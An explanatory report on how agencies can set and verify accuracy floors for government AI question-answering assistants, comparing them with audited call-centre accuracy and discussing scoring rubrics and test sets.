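# Setting and Verifying Acceptable Error Rates for Government Question-Answering Assistants

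## What is an accuracy floor, and why does an agency need one?

A government question-answering assistant is an AI system, run by or for a public body, that answers the public's questions about official rules and services. A parent in the United Kingdom might ask, "I earn £65,000 and my partner earns £30,000. Do we have to pay back our Child Benefit?" The correct answer is that the higher earner pays back a quarter of it as a tax charge. Every assistant now in use gets some such questions wrong. An accuracy floor is the lowest accuracy an agency will accept from its assistant for a class of questions.

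Several governments have built such systems. GOV.UK Chat answers from the guidance on the British government's website. It launched officially in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Canada's federal government has been testing AI Answers on its own website since the summer of 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* schedules the launch for the 2026–27 fiscal year. Canada's tax authority has a separate chatbot for general tax questions, and the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* tells users, "Use this information at your own risk." New York City released its MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023 and had taken it down by February 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that reporters had found answers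 that would have led businesses to break the law. The White House launched America.gov, the most recent of the five, on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration operates it, and it draws on 29,000 government websites, according to Scribner's *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026).

### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds official pages that look relevant and a language model writes an answer from them. The relevant page for the Child Benefit question is GOV.UK's *High Income Child Benefit Charge*. A person with an income over £60,000 pays back 1% of the benefit for every £200 above that threshold, and all of it if their income is above £80,000. Someone with an income of £65,000 is £5,000 over the threshold, which is 25 steps of £200, so they pay back 25%.

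GOV.UK Chat first sends the question to a router. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes this as a language model that classifies what the user wants, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that published guidance can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. The router could mistake "Do we have to pay" for a request for advice, which the service does not attempt to give, and redirect the parent. The parent would then get no answer but would not be misled.

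Worse errors start with a false premise in the question. Suppose the parent had written, "I earn £65,000, so we can't claim Child Benefit. What other help is there?" The parent is mistaken, because the charge does not change the amount a family can claim, as the charity Turn2us explains in *High income Child Benefit tax charge*. If an assistant accepts the premise and lists other schemes, every sentence in its answer may be true, but the family goes without the three-quarters of the benefit it could have kept.

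The parent has also left out details that affect the charge, which depends on "adjusted net income". This figure includes savings interest and excludes certain pension contributions. If the £65,000 is a salary before £5,000 of such contributions is deducted, the couple owes nothing. If there is instead £3,000 of savings interest to add, the charge is 40%. A clarifying question would settle it, and AI Answers can ask one. In a demonstration recorded in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), it asked a user who reported trouble signing in for more detail before giving any instructions. But the Canada.ca Experience Office, which runs the trials, noticed that some users did not seem to scroll down far enough to answer such questions. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk analysed logs from a different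 system, which was connected to all GOV.UK content, and concluded that answering straight away can mean misinterpreting what the person needs.

GOV.UK Chat then searches its index, which in October 2025 held about 100,000 pages split into roughly 700,000 passages, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The publishing system sends every new or changed page to the index, so outdated copies should not remain there. The search can still return the old rule, though, because some people still owe the charge for earlier years and the current page includes both versions. Up to the 2023–24 tax year, the charge was 1% for every £100 over £50,000. Under that rule, the parent would have to repay everything on an income of £65,000.

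AI Answers has no standing index and downloads pages when a question arrives. Neither a standing index nor a fresh download helps if nobody has updated the page. During the third Canadian trial, Employment and Social Development Canada found that its own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms.

The search can also return the wrong page, especially when two schemes are similar. A pensioner in Aberdeen who asks about help with heating costs might get an answer from GOV.UK's *Winter Fuel Payment*, which describes a payment that people in Scotland cannot receive. The right source is Social Security Scotland's *Pensioners to benefit from winter heating support* (2026), which covers a payment with a similar name and the same £35,000 income limit. The question may not reveal where the pensioner lives.

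Cutting pages into passages causes further misses. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system that was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. It failed to retrieve the passage with the answer because that passage mentioned only "the country". The equivalent here would be a passage that contains the £50,000 threshold but not the tax years it applies to. The Government Digital Service splits pages along their headings and gives the model those headings with each passage, which should make such misses rarer.

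A model can find the right page and still misread it. *High Income Child Benefit Charge* specifies that the threshold applies to "individual income", not household income. A model that adds the two salaries gets £95,000 and a charge of 100%. A model may also report the rule correctly but omit a condition. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) describes this failure in an assistant for software manuals, where the search worked but the answer omitted a caveat, a constraint or one part of several. *TaSR-RAG* (2026), a study of questions that need several steps of reasoning, likewise identifies using the evidence faithfully as the main bottleneck once the right evidence has been found.

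Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine through a deliberately untuned system, and an automatic grader marked 832 of the answers wrong. Their classifier attributed 239 of these errors to how the documents had been split up, 262 to the search, 59 to the ranking of the results and 272 to the writing of the answer. Only 34 of the errors were fabrications, the "hallucinations" that dominate public discussion of AI error. These counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible stage only 58% of the time. They also leave out faults in the source documents, a large omission for a government website. Still, they suggest that an agency that measures only fabrication will miss most of its wrong answers.

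After GOV.UK Chat drafts an answer, a language model runs a safety check on the draft for unwanted advice and for lapses in tone, language and quality. AI Answers has a similar layer that also checks accuracy. Such a check can catch the error of summing household income if it compares the draft with the page. It is unlikely to catch errors that come from an outdated page, or from pension contributions the user never mentioned, because in those cases the draft agrees with its source.

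The last safeguard is the reader. GOV.UK Chat always links to the pages it used and reminds users to check the answer. AI Answers shows a single link, because its designers found that a list of sources leaves people unsure which to trust. In the third trial, departments' most common complaint was that this link led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. Links let users discover when the assistant has misread a page, but users may not follow them. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users in a pilot of an early prototype underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because the answers came from GOV.UK. The model in that pilot is long obsolete, but there is no obvious reason to think users' attitudes have changed.

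### The terms

A floor is a statement about measured quantities, of which two matter most:

- The **error rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.
- The **answer rate** is the number of answers given divided by the number of in-scope questions asked.

An assistant that receives 1,000 in-scope questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong has an answer rate of 80%, an error rate of 5% and an accuracy of 95%. If its engineers make it more cautious, so that it declines another 200 doubtful questions and gets 15 of the remaining 600 wrong, the error rate halves to 2.5% but the answer rate falls to 60%. Whether the public is better off depends on what the people who asked those 200 questions do next. An agency that publishes only the accuracy figure hides the fall in the answer rate.

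An accuracy floor of 95% means an error rate of at most 5%. Some people call it an "error floor", which can cause confusion because engineers also use that phrase for the error that remains however much they improve a system. The agency chooses its accuracy floor as a standard, but it has to discover the remaining error, which is a property of the technology. If this remaining error is higher than the agency will tolerate for some class of questions, the assistant should not answer those questions.

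### Why official answers need a standard

A search engine returns a list of pages, and the reader sees who published each one and chooses which to read. An official assistant returns a conclusion under the government's name. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for clear official explanations of the law that do not highlight its underlying complexity. Leaflets and web pages simplified the law this way long before AI. An assistant simplifies the page again, to around four sentences in the case of AI Answers, and each simplification can drop the exception that applies to the person asking.

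People act on what they read, such as by filing a return or deciding not to claim. In the Canadian demonstration, Gil Côté, the product manager for AI Answers, pointed out that people who misunderstand an eligibility rule or a filing date make honest mistakes that can be costly.

How often an error is repeated matters at least as much. A call-centre agent who misremembers the £60,000 threshold misinforms the callers who reach that agent, but an assistant with the same fault can misinform nearly everyone who asks until somebody notices. Blank and Osofsky's *Automated Agencies* estimates that automated tools already respond to millions of legal inquiries a year for the US federal government. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the department responsible for GOV.UK Chat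 thinks the chatbot could handle up to half of them.

Call-centre staff who share a faulty script also repeat its faults, but an agency can correct an assistant for everyone at once, which it cannot do with what a thousand employees remember. How quickly it can make the correction depends on the assistant's design. AI Answers takes special instructions by department, and its team added one within an hour of the 2025 federal budget announcement. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at particular queries because every improvement to GOV.UK Chat has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. With either design, errors that repeat also cluster by subject. An assistant with 95% overall accuracy might get one answer in twenty wrong on every subject, or it might be near-perfect on most subjects and wrong for almost everybody who asks about Child Benefit. This is the reason for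 setting floors by class of question.

Without a stated number, claims about quality are hard to test. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat describes the version then in use as "beating industry standards", but gives neither the standard nor the score. The claim may well be true, but a minister, an auditor or a parent cannot learn from it how many wrong answers the government considers too many.

### Guidance, accounts and decisions

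A parent who asks "How does the charge work for someone on £65,000?" wants general guidance. If the same parent asks "How much do I owe for last year?", the question is about their account, and a correct reply requires their tax record. The parent could also request a decision, which is the tax authority's own determination, with legal force, that they owe a certain sum.

Agencies mostly keep their assistants to guidance. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot handles general matters such as filing deadlines, and anyone with an account-specific question has to sign in and ask for a human agent. The DSIT record for GOV.UK Chat states, under appeals, that "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." The boundary is less clear than these arrangements imply, because applying a general rule to the income a user has just typed in looks much like a personal assessment. It is even less clear on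 America.gov, where users can upload letters from agencies and ask about them. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports plans for the site to handle forms, applications and renewals from 2027. The accuracy floor described here applies to guidance, since account answers and decisions also raise problems of data access, due process and appeal, and need standards of their own.

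### What an agency has to choose

Setting a floor takes three choices. First, the agency must decide what counts as an error, including whether "you pay back 25%" is wrong if it leaves out pension contributions, and how to score the partial answers GOV.UK Chat gives when the guidance doesn't fully cover a question. Second, it must pick a number, which can reasonably be stricter for answers about a tax charge than for answers about an office's opening hours. Third, it must decide what proof it will accept that the assistant meets that number, both before and after launch. Proving this takes more checking than people tend to expect. If an agency marks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds three wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the agency has not yet shown that the true rate is below 5%.

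## How often do call-centre staff give wrong answers?

An agency can't easily judge an assistant's 5% error rate without a baseline, meaning the accuracy and reach of whatever the public would otherwise use. For tax and benefits, that has long been the telephone. Auditors measure the accuracy of telephone staff in two ways. In a test call, an auditor poses as a member of the public and asks a question whose answer the auditor already knows. In a recording review, a marker listens to real calls and judges what the agent told the caller. Canadian tax agents scored 17% for accuracy in test calls on one subject and 92% in a review of recordings on all subjects.

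### Canada's test calls

Between February and May 2025, federal auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency's lines for individual tax, benefits and business tax. They asked up to five general questions that an agent could answer without opening the caller's file. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), agents were accurate 17% of the time on individual tax, 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. The auditors marked completeness separately, and agents gave complete answers 17%, 33% and 31% of the time, respectively.

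The test calls left out questions about a caller's own account, such as the status of a benefit application. The auditors covered these by marking 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each area. Each cell below gives accuracy, with completeness in brackets.

| Area | General questions, test calls | General questions, recordings | Account questions, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% (17%) | 50% (38%) | 93% (86%) |
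| Benefits | 56% (33%) | 89% (89%) | 98% (90%) |
| Business tax | 54% (31%) | 80% (80%) | 71% (61%) |

The middle column is based on very few calls. Only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general, so 51 recordings should contain around ten general calls. The published percentages match 8 general calls on individual tax, 9 on benefits and 10 on business tax. If those counts are right, the 50% for individual tax is four calls out of eight. That is enough to suggest that agents handle questions about individual-tax accounts better than general questions about individual tax, but far too few calls to estimate how often they answer the general questions correctly. On business tax, agents did somewhat worse on account questions than on general ones.

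### The agency's reply

The agency responded in November 2025 with *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, which put its accuracy at 92% for the fiscal year so far, based on a quality programme that reviews more than 100,000 recordings a year. The agency also said that about 80% of its calls concern a caller's own account, that only 50 of the 167 test calls were about individual tax, and that general questions leave "less room for precise answers" because so much depends on circumstances. The responsible minister, Wayne Long, accepted the audit's findings but told a parliamentary committee that 167 calls "isn't the best sub-sample" for an agency that receives 30 million a year (Medicine Hat News, 2025).

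The small sample is a weaker objection than the choice of questions. If 50 answers were drawn at random and 17% were right, the true rate for that kind of question would be between about 9% and 30%. More calls would narrow that range but not bring it close to 92%. The audit report does not include the questions or the criteria for a right answer, so an outsider cannot tell whether the questions were typical or unusually hard.

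The point about account calls is fair, but it explains only part of the gap. If account questions made up 80% of calls and agents answered all of them correctly, they would still need to get 60% of general questions right to reach 92% accuracy overall. The test-call results average about 29% when weighted by the number of calls each area's agents answer, and at that rate overall accuracy could not exceed 86%. Either the auditors' questions were harder than ordinary ones, or the agency marks more generously than the auditors.

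The test calls seem to have been harder than real calls, and the auditors seem to have marked more strictly than the agency. The auditors marked general answers higher in the recordings than in their test calls. Real callers' general questions include requests for another department's contact details, whereas every test call was about tax or benefit rules. But the auditors' scores for the recordings still work out at about 83% accurate and 75% complete across the agency's normal mix of calls, below the 92%. Part of that difference could be real improvement, since the 92% covers a fiscal year that began in April 2025, near the end of the period the auditors examined.

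The auditors checked the agency's marking more directly by re-marking 51 calls from its own quality reviews. On business tax, the agency had rated 100% of the calls accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 90% accurate and 50% complete. On individual tax, the agency's figure was 87%, and the auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete. On benefits, the agency's figure was 80%, and the auditors found 80% accurate and 60% complete. These percentages fit samples of 10, 31 and 10 calls, so the business tax gap probably reflects one inaccurate call and five incomplete ones. With those sample sizes, the agency had passed 45 of the 51 calls, while the auditors found 43 accurate and only 34 complete. The disagreement was mostly about how much an agent could leave out, rather than whether what the agent said was true.

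Some of the reviews also had more basic faults. One reviewer passed a call as accurate after checking a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. In another case, the reviewer caught an error but the agency did nothing to correct what the caller had been told. Agents also had little incentive to be thorough, because accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of their performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. The agency has agreed to revise the scoring.

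Complaints and satisfaction surveys are no substitute for marking answers. The Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's *Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's 2025-2026 annual report highlights surge in complaints and seven recommendations* (June 2026) reports that many callers found the information from contact-centre agents incomplete, inaccurate or unclear, and lists this among the most prominent areas of concern. But the audit counted only 4,104 complaints about contact-centre service in 2024–25, about one for every 2,500 calls that agents answered. Most callers who get a wrong answer cannot tell that it is wrong, at least until a tax bill arrives. The agency's 77% satisfaction rate came from surveys of fewer than 2% of answered calls and excluded everyone who never got through.

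### Getting through

The agency's agents answered only 10.4 million (32%) of the 32.2 million calls it received in 2024–25. Callers hung up before getting through on 7.6 million calls, and the system diverted 8.6 million to automated services without offering an agent. Those who reached an agent waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as the year before. The auditors' calls to the general lines lasted 50 minutes on average, including 17 minutes with an agent, who put them on hold for more than a quarter of that time.

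Agents answered 31% of calls about individual tax, a figure roughly equivalent to the answer rate used for assistants. If callers with general questions got through at that rate, and 17% of those who did heard an accurate answer, about one call in twenty ended with a right answer from an agent. This understates the agency's performance, because people who fail to get through call again. The agency estimates that its 25 to 32 million calls a year come from 16 to 17 million people.

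Access has improved since the audit. The agency added about 1,250 agents in the autumn of 2025, and its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* reports that the share of individual callers it serves rose from 35% to more than 80% by February 2026. In the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request*, the ombudsperson objected that this measure does not reflect how long people wait. Still, an assistant launched in 2026 competes with a telephone service that serves a much larger share of callers than it did when auditors examined it in early 2025.

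### Tax questions in the United States

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published two relevant reports in June 2026. Its auditors listened to recordings of 200 of the nearly 3.8 million calls made between February and May 2025. *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) reports that 52 of the 200 calls (26%) fell short of quality service.

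Inaccurate information accounts for only part of that 26%. The auditors counted 14 instances of it, equal to 7% of the sample, and some of those involved an agent who sent the caller to the wrong department or asked too few questions. They also counted 22 instances in which the call dropped, the agent hung up or a promised transfer never happened, 20 of excessive time on hold and 7 of discourtesy. The 7% is not an estimate for all callers, because TIGTA sampled small telephone lines about as heavily as large ones. The lines dealt with balances due, underreported income, account changes, identity theft and cases with the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers with problems. Nearly all of that is account work, so the figure should be compared with the account column of the Canadian table. An earlier review, TIGTA's *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers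 Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (2025), assessed professionalism but did not check accuracy.

In early 2025, TIGTA auditors posing as taxpayers made 91 unannounced visits to 82 IRS walk-in centres and asked one of three general tax law questions each time. *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (TIGTA, 2026) reports wrong answers in 28 of the 61 visits in which staff gave full assistance, or 46%. Twenty of the 28 were answers to a question about how a newly married person could get their share of a joint refund when their spouse's last refund had gone towards an old tax debt. Staff gave four wrong answers to each of the other two questions, which were about selling a home after a job move and a credit for college tuition. The report does not say how often the auditors asked each question, so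 readers cannot calculate separate error rates. TIGTA also chose centres near its own staff and warns against projecting the results to other centres.

IRS rules require walk-in staff to use a software tool that asks a series of questions and generates the answer. The auditors saw that staff did not always open it, so many of the errors probably came from employees who relied on memory when the tool would have given them the right answer.

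In the remaining 30 visits, security guards turned the auditors away nine times, the centre was unexpectedly closed twice, and 19 times an employee, often a greeter at the door, gave a brief wrong or incomplete answer. Of all 91 visits, 33 (36%) ended with a right answer. Getting through by telephone is no easier. The IRS received 48.1 million calls in the 2026 filing season, and its staff answered 21% of them after an average hold of 14 minutes, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026). A year earlier, they answered 25% after an average of 8 minutes.

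### Medicare's test calls

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, had a similar gap between test calls and recording reviews. In July 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 420 test calls to Medicare's public help line. It received accurate answers in 61% of the calls, inaccurate ones in 29% and no answer in 10%, often because the line had transferred the caller to a closed office (GAO, *Medicare*, 2004). For an assistant, this would be an answer rate of 90% and an error rate of about 32% among answered calls.

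These results are far too old to use as a baseline, but GAO documented its method much better than the Canadian auditors did. It drafted 20 questions from the help line's most common topics and had the agency that runs Medicare confirm the answers. It then picked six without revealing which, asked each 70 times, and spread the calls across the day and week to match normal traffic. The report includes the questions and the criteria for a right answer.

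Callers asked each question 70 times, and accuracy varied widely between questions, which the overall average does not show. Staff were right 81% of the time about whether someone with supplementary insurance could have a drug discount card, but only 20% of the time about whether a woman who stated three sources of income qualified for a $600 credit towards her prescriptions. Most of them added up her total income, although some of it did not count, and they seem never to have opened the second script that listed the exclusions. An assistant that finds one relevant passage and misses another would fail in much the same way. Staff could also misread a script they did open. One told the caller that Medicare would pay for a power wheelchair only if it would fit in the trunk of the patient's car, because they had misunderstood a rule about "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength.

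The agency objected that GAO had marked incomplete answers as inaccurate. GAO replied that four of its six questions had only one required element, and that omitting an element from either of the other two would mislead the caller. For example, answering yes to the wheelchair question was misleading unless the caller was also told about the patient's share of the cost, which was at least $1,000.

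Medicare's routine monitoring produced much higher accuracy figures than test calls did. In April 2004, a consultant made 49 test calls about the new drug card and drug benefit and found accuracy between 39% and 69%, depending on the question. Routine monitoring that month, which covered calls on all topics, put accuracy at about 94%. The monitoring checklist had no specific criteria for accuracy, and a call could pass if the agent said something correct that did not fully answer the question.

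Monitoring failed more badly on the separate lines that doctors and other providers used for billing questions. GAO asked four questions, 75 times each, across 34 of these call centres. Another GAO report, *Medicare* (2004), classes 4% of the answers as correct and complete, 42% as partly correct or incomplete and 54% as incorrect. The agency's own billing experts validated the marking. Only about one in twenty of the calls that staff answered on these lines were about billing policy, and most centres had to review just one provider call per employee each month. A supervisor could therefore expect to hear a given employee answer a policy question about once in twenty months. Many reviewers also could not see which documents the employee had consulted.

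After Medicare introduced its drug benefit, GAO put five questions to the programme's public help line, 100 times each. Staff gave inadequate or incorrect answers about a third of the time, according to California Healthline's *Drug Benefit Help Line Offers Inadequate Answers*. Accuracy can improve, however. In the early 2000s, the IRS raised the accuracy of its telephone answers on tax law from 79% to 85% within a year, after it identified the kinds of question its staff were getting wrong and trained them on those.

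### Choosing a baseline

An assistant that gives general guidance should be compared with staff answering general questions. This rules out the Canada Revenue Agency's 92% and TIGTA's 7%, because both are based mostly on account questions. The remaining figures show staff doing worse, with error rates of about a third on Medicare's public line in 2004, 46% at the IRS walk-in centres and 83% in the Canadian test calls on individual tax. Each figure comes from a handful of chosen questions, so an agency should not use any of them as its own baseline. Together, though, they make it unlikely that staff in such services answer 90% of general questions correctly.

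The agency would do better to run its own test calls and put the same questions to the assistant in the same weeks. It can take the questions from recordings of general calls, in the callers' own words, so that easy and hard ones appear about as often as they do in practice. If it settles the correct answers beforehand, as GAO does, including what a complete answer must contain, it will avoid much of the later argument. The markers should come from outside the call centre and, as far as possible, not know whether a person or the assistant gave each answer. This is difficult to arrange because transcribed speech rarely reads like written text.

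Test callers also need a fact sheet. If the parent who earns £65,000 asks about Child Benefit and the agent replies "you pay back a quarter", a reviewer listening to the recording will hear the rule applied correctly. Only a test caller with a fact sheet listing £5,000 of pension contributions, not yet deducted from that salary, can show that the agent should have asked about them. The caller should volunteer the same details to the agent and to the assistant, and give both the same replies if they ask for more.

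At the Canadian average of 50 minutes per call, 150 test calls take 125 hours. The Canadian auditors tried only six questions on the agency's chatbot, which is too few to support a comparison with staff. Reviewing recordings costs less per call and remains the only practical way to learn what people really ask, so an agency needs these reviews to choose its test questions and decide how much weight to give each one.

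The results should also include unanswered calls, listed separately from wrong answers and alongside waiting times. An assistant that answers immediately may help someone who would otherwise have given up after half an hour on hold. That depends on where the person would have turned next, which for a growing number of people is a general chatbot.

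## What counts as a wrong answer, and how are answers scored?

To compare an assistant with call-centre staff, an agency has to mark both by the same rubric (the written rules for scoring an answer). When Canada's auditors re-marked the tax agency's calls, most of the disagreement was about what staff could leave out. Written answers raise the same problem. Suppose a parent in the United Kingdom asks, "Our baby is ten weeks old. My salary is £70,000 before £5,000 of pension contributions, and my partner earns £30,000. How much Child Benefit would we keep?"

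The pension contributions bring the income that counts down to £65,000, so the family would pay back a quarter of the benefit and keep the rest. The tax authority backdates a claim by three months at most, which gives the parents about three weeks before they start to lose money. An assistant might give any of four answers:

- A complete answer: "You would keep three quarters, because your income counts as £65,000. Claim soon, as we backdate payments by three months at most."
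- An incomplete answer: "You would keep three quarters, because your income counts as £65,000."
- A generic answer: "Someone with an income of £70,000 keeps half of their Child Benefit."
- A refusal: "I can't work out amounts. Please use the Child Benefit tax calculator."

The generic answer is true for people whose income is £70,000 after deductions. This parent isn't one of them, and might decide because of it that a claim isn't worth the trouble. The refusal also contains nothing false, so a rubric that penalised only false statements would pass all four answers.

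### The British and Canadian rubrics

The Government Digital Service evaluates GOV.UK Chat on six criteria:

- Groundedness: the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK text that the search retrieved.
- Relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- Factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- Factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details.
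- Reliability: performance and answers stay consistent.
- Reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate output.

The team wanted every new version to improve on at least one of these without getting worse on any other. This rule guards against backsliding, but it compares each version only with the one before and sets no minimum.

The published accuracy figure follows a stricter rule. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The answer that omits the three-month limit would therefore be inaccurate, although everything in it is true. The latest score is 90%, and the Government Digital Service says that "inaccurate" answers have often dealt with some parts of the question but not others. It doesn't say how many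 of these answers contained a false statement, so readers can't judge how dangerous the other 10% are.

GOV.UK Chat is designed to give a partial answer when guidance doesn't fully cover a question, but under this rule its assessors may mark that answer as inaccurate. Engineers could raise the accuracy score by making the assistant refuse such questions, but that would lower the answer rate. The test also needs some out-of-scope questions, for which a refusal is the right answer.

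Canada's markers count accurate answers and, separately, "golden" ones, which are fully correct and useful. In the second trial of AI Answers, the Canada.ca Experience Office counted 95% of marked answers as accurate but only 80.5% as golden. The golden share had risen from 66% in the first trial, while the error rate had fallen by only one percentage point, so the accuracy score alone would have shown little of this improvement.

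| Rubric | Complete answer | Incomplete answer | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| British "accurate" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Canadian "accurate" | Pass | Probably pass | Fail |
| Canadian "golden" | Pass | Probably fail | Fail |

The scores of 95% and 90% don't show that the Canadian assistant is better, because British assessors would probably have failed some of its answers that were accurate but not golden. Their score for the same trial could have been anywhere between about 80% and 95%. An accuracy floor is therefore hard to interpret unless the agency publishes the rubric with it.

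### Scoring an answer in parts

Some rubrics score the parts of an answer individually. Fast's *Sentence by sentence* describes how experts score each sentence of an AI Answers reply, and its link, separately. The reason Fast gives is that one wrong sentence in an otherwise correct answer can make someone lose a benefit or spoil an application.

Averaging the pieces loses that advantage. According to its documentation, *react answers*, an early prototype converted users' negative feedback into a total score, with the sentences weighted at 75% and the link at 25%. If one sentence out of four is false and scores zero, while the other sentences and the link get full marks, the total is 81%, even though the false sentence may be the one that states how much the family keeps. Sentence scores help engineers find faults, but when accuracy is measured against a floor, a single false statement that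 matters should fail the whole answer.

A finer method checks each claim in an answer separately. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language models on questions about British government services. One model splits an answer into claims, and a judge model checks each claim against a reference answer, which is the agreed right answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 100%. The final score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

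Suppose the reference for the Child Benefit question contains three facts: the income that counts is £65,000, the family keeps three quarters of the benefit, and backdating stops at three months. The incomplete answer contains two claims, both supported, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 67% and its score is 80%. An answer that covers all three facts but gives "half" instead of "three quarters" has 67% precision and 67% recall, so its score is 67%. That is only 13 points lower, although the mistake may be much worse.

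Another flaw in the formula is that it counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. If the incomplete answer added "so you would pay back a quarter", a judge would probably accept that as a third supported claim, and the score would rise to 100% even though the time limit was still missing. An agency that cares about completeness should instead check that each fact in the reference appears in the answer.

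Majithia and colleagues sensibly exclude refusals from scoring and report them separately. Their classifier also counts a response as a refusal if it corrects a mistaken assumption without then answering the question. That correction may be the most useful thing an assistant could tell a parent who wrongly believes that a £65,000 salary rules out Child Benefit.

### When the official page is wrong

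An answer can match its source perfectly and still mislead, for example when the source is out of date. In CIC News' *We asked AI 10 immigration questions*, a chatbot said that a valid job offer earns 50 or 200 extra points in Canada's ranking of skilled applicants, but Canada had stopped awarding those points on 25 March 2025. If the immigration department had left the old rule on its website, an official assistant could have given the same answer and been perfectly grounded in its source.

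Checking for accuracy in the British sense might also miss this. It can catch an answer drawn from the wrong page, but an answer that repeats an outdated GOV.UK page still agrees with GOV.UK. Only a marker who knows the current rule can see the error, so the people who administer the rule should supply the reference answer.

Such an answer should count as wrong, because the person who relies on it suffers the same loss whoever is to blame. The marker can record the cause separately, so the complaint goes to the page's owner and not to the engineers.

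### Building a test set

A test set is a list of questions with their reference answers. Real questions are best, but an assistant that hasn't launched has no logs of them. Canada.ca's *Iterative design for AI help applications* suggests starting with the feedback that visitors leave on government web pages, up to 4,000 comments a weekday, after removing any in which the system has blanked out personal information. Many of these comments are questions. They come disproportionately from people who couldn't find what they wanted, so they are probably harder than average.

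Once a pilot begins, its logs are a better source of test questions because they contain questions that staff would be unlikely to invent. In June 2025, 12% of the questions put to AI Answers were one or two words long, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). The team blocked very short questions the following month, so a test set from June would have been out of date by July.

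Invented questions are easy to produce and cover subjects that few people ask about. Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and answers from each one, in the voices of people of different ages, incomes, education and regions. This produced 22,066 pairs. They used posts from online forums as a guide to style, because models otherwise write stiffer questions than people do. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, so the correctness of the rest depends heavily on the model that wrote them.

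This method has two further weaknesses for an agency. Every page produced about the same number of questions, whereas 42% of questions in the first Canadian trial were about immigration. Each question was also written from a page that answers it, so the set barely tests how an assistant responds when the guidance doesn't contain the answer.

The agency can combine the two sources by drawing real questions at random within each subject and language, and inventing some to fill the gaps. Rare subjects and languages need more questions than their share of traffic would give them. In the second Canadian trial, experts scored 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French, about four per language. Those scores resembled the English and French ones overall, but four answers are too few to reveal a serious weakness in a language such as Punjabi. Because the extra questions overrepresent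 rare groups, the agency has to weight each group by its real share of traffic when it calculates the overall figure.

In Canada, French answers should be sampled separately because early versions of AI Answers were less accurate in French and more likely to invent French web addresses. The team fixed most of these problems by having the system write in English first and then translate (Canada.ca Experience Office, *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day*, 2026). Welsh answers should likewise be sampled separately in the United Kingdom, and the Open Data Institute, the research body that produced CitizenQuery, plans to add Welsh to it.

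Follow-up questions need testing within their conversations, because a question like "What if my income goes up?" has no right answer on its own. In the third Canadian trial, follow-ups were 2% more likely to contain errors. AI Answers allows only three questions per conversation, partly because it drifted away from official content in longer ones. Another useful test changes one detail at a time. The Canadian team has begun to do this with 15 kinds of change to look for bias, since an irrelevant detail about the person should not affect the answer. The same test can check that relevant details do affect it. If the tester deletes the pension contributions from the Child Benefit question, the answer should change from three quarters to half.

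As with test calls, experts should write the reference answers in advance. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes how economists wrote 60 questions, with model answers and sources, for an assistant on government impact assessments. Each reference should list the essential facts, the page that contains them and the date of the last check. Majithia and colleagues expected their references to go out of date almost as soon as they published them. An outdated reference makes the marker fail a correct answer. GOV.UK Chat's index already receives every page change, so the agency could use those changes to flag references for review.

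Some of the test questions also have to be kept from the system. According to the Canada School of Public Service, AI Answers draws on earlier answers that experts have approved. This should improve its service to the public, but a test that reused those questions would partly measure its ability to copy approved answers.

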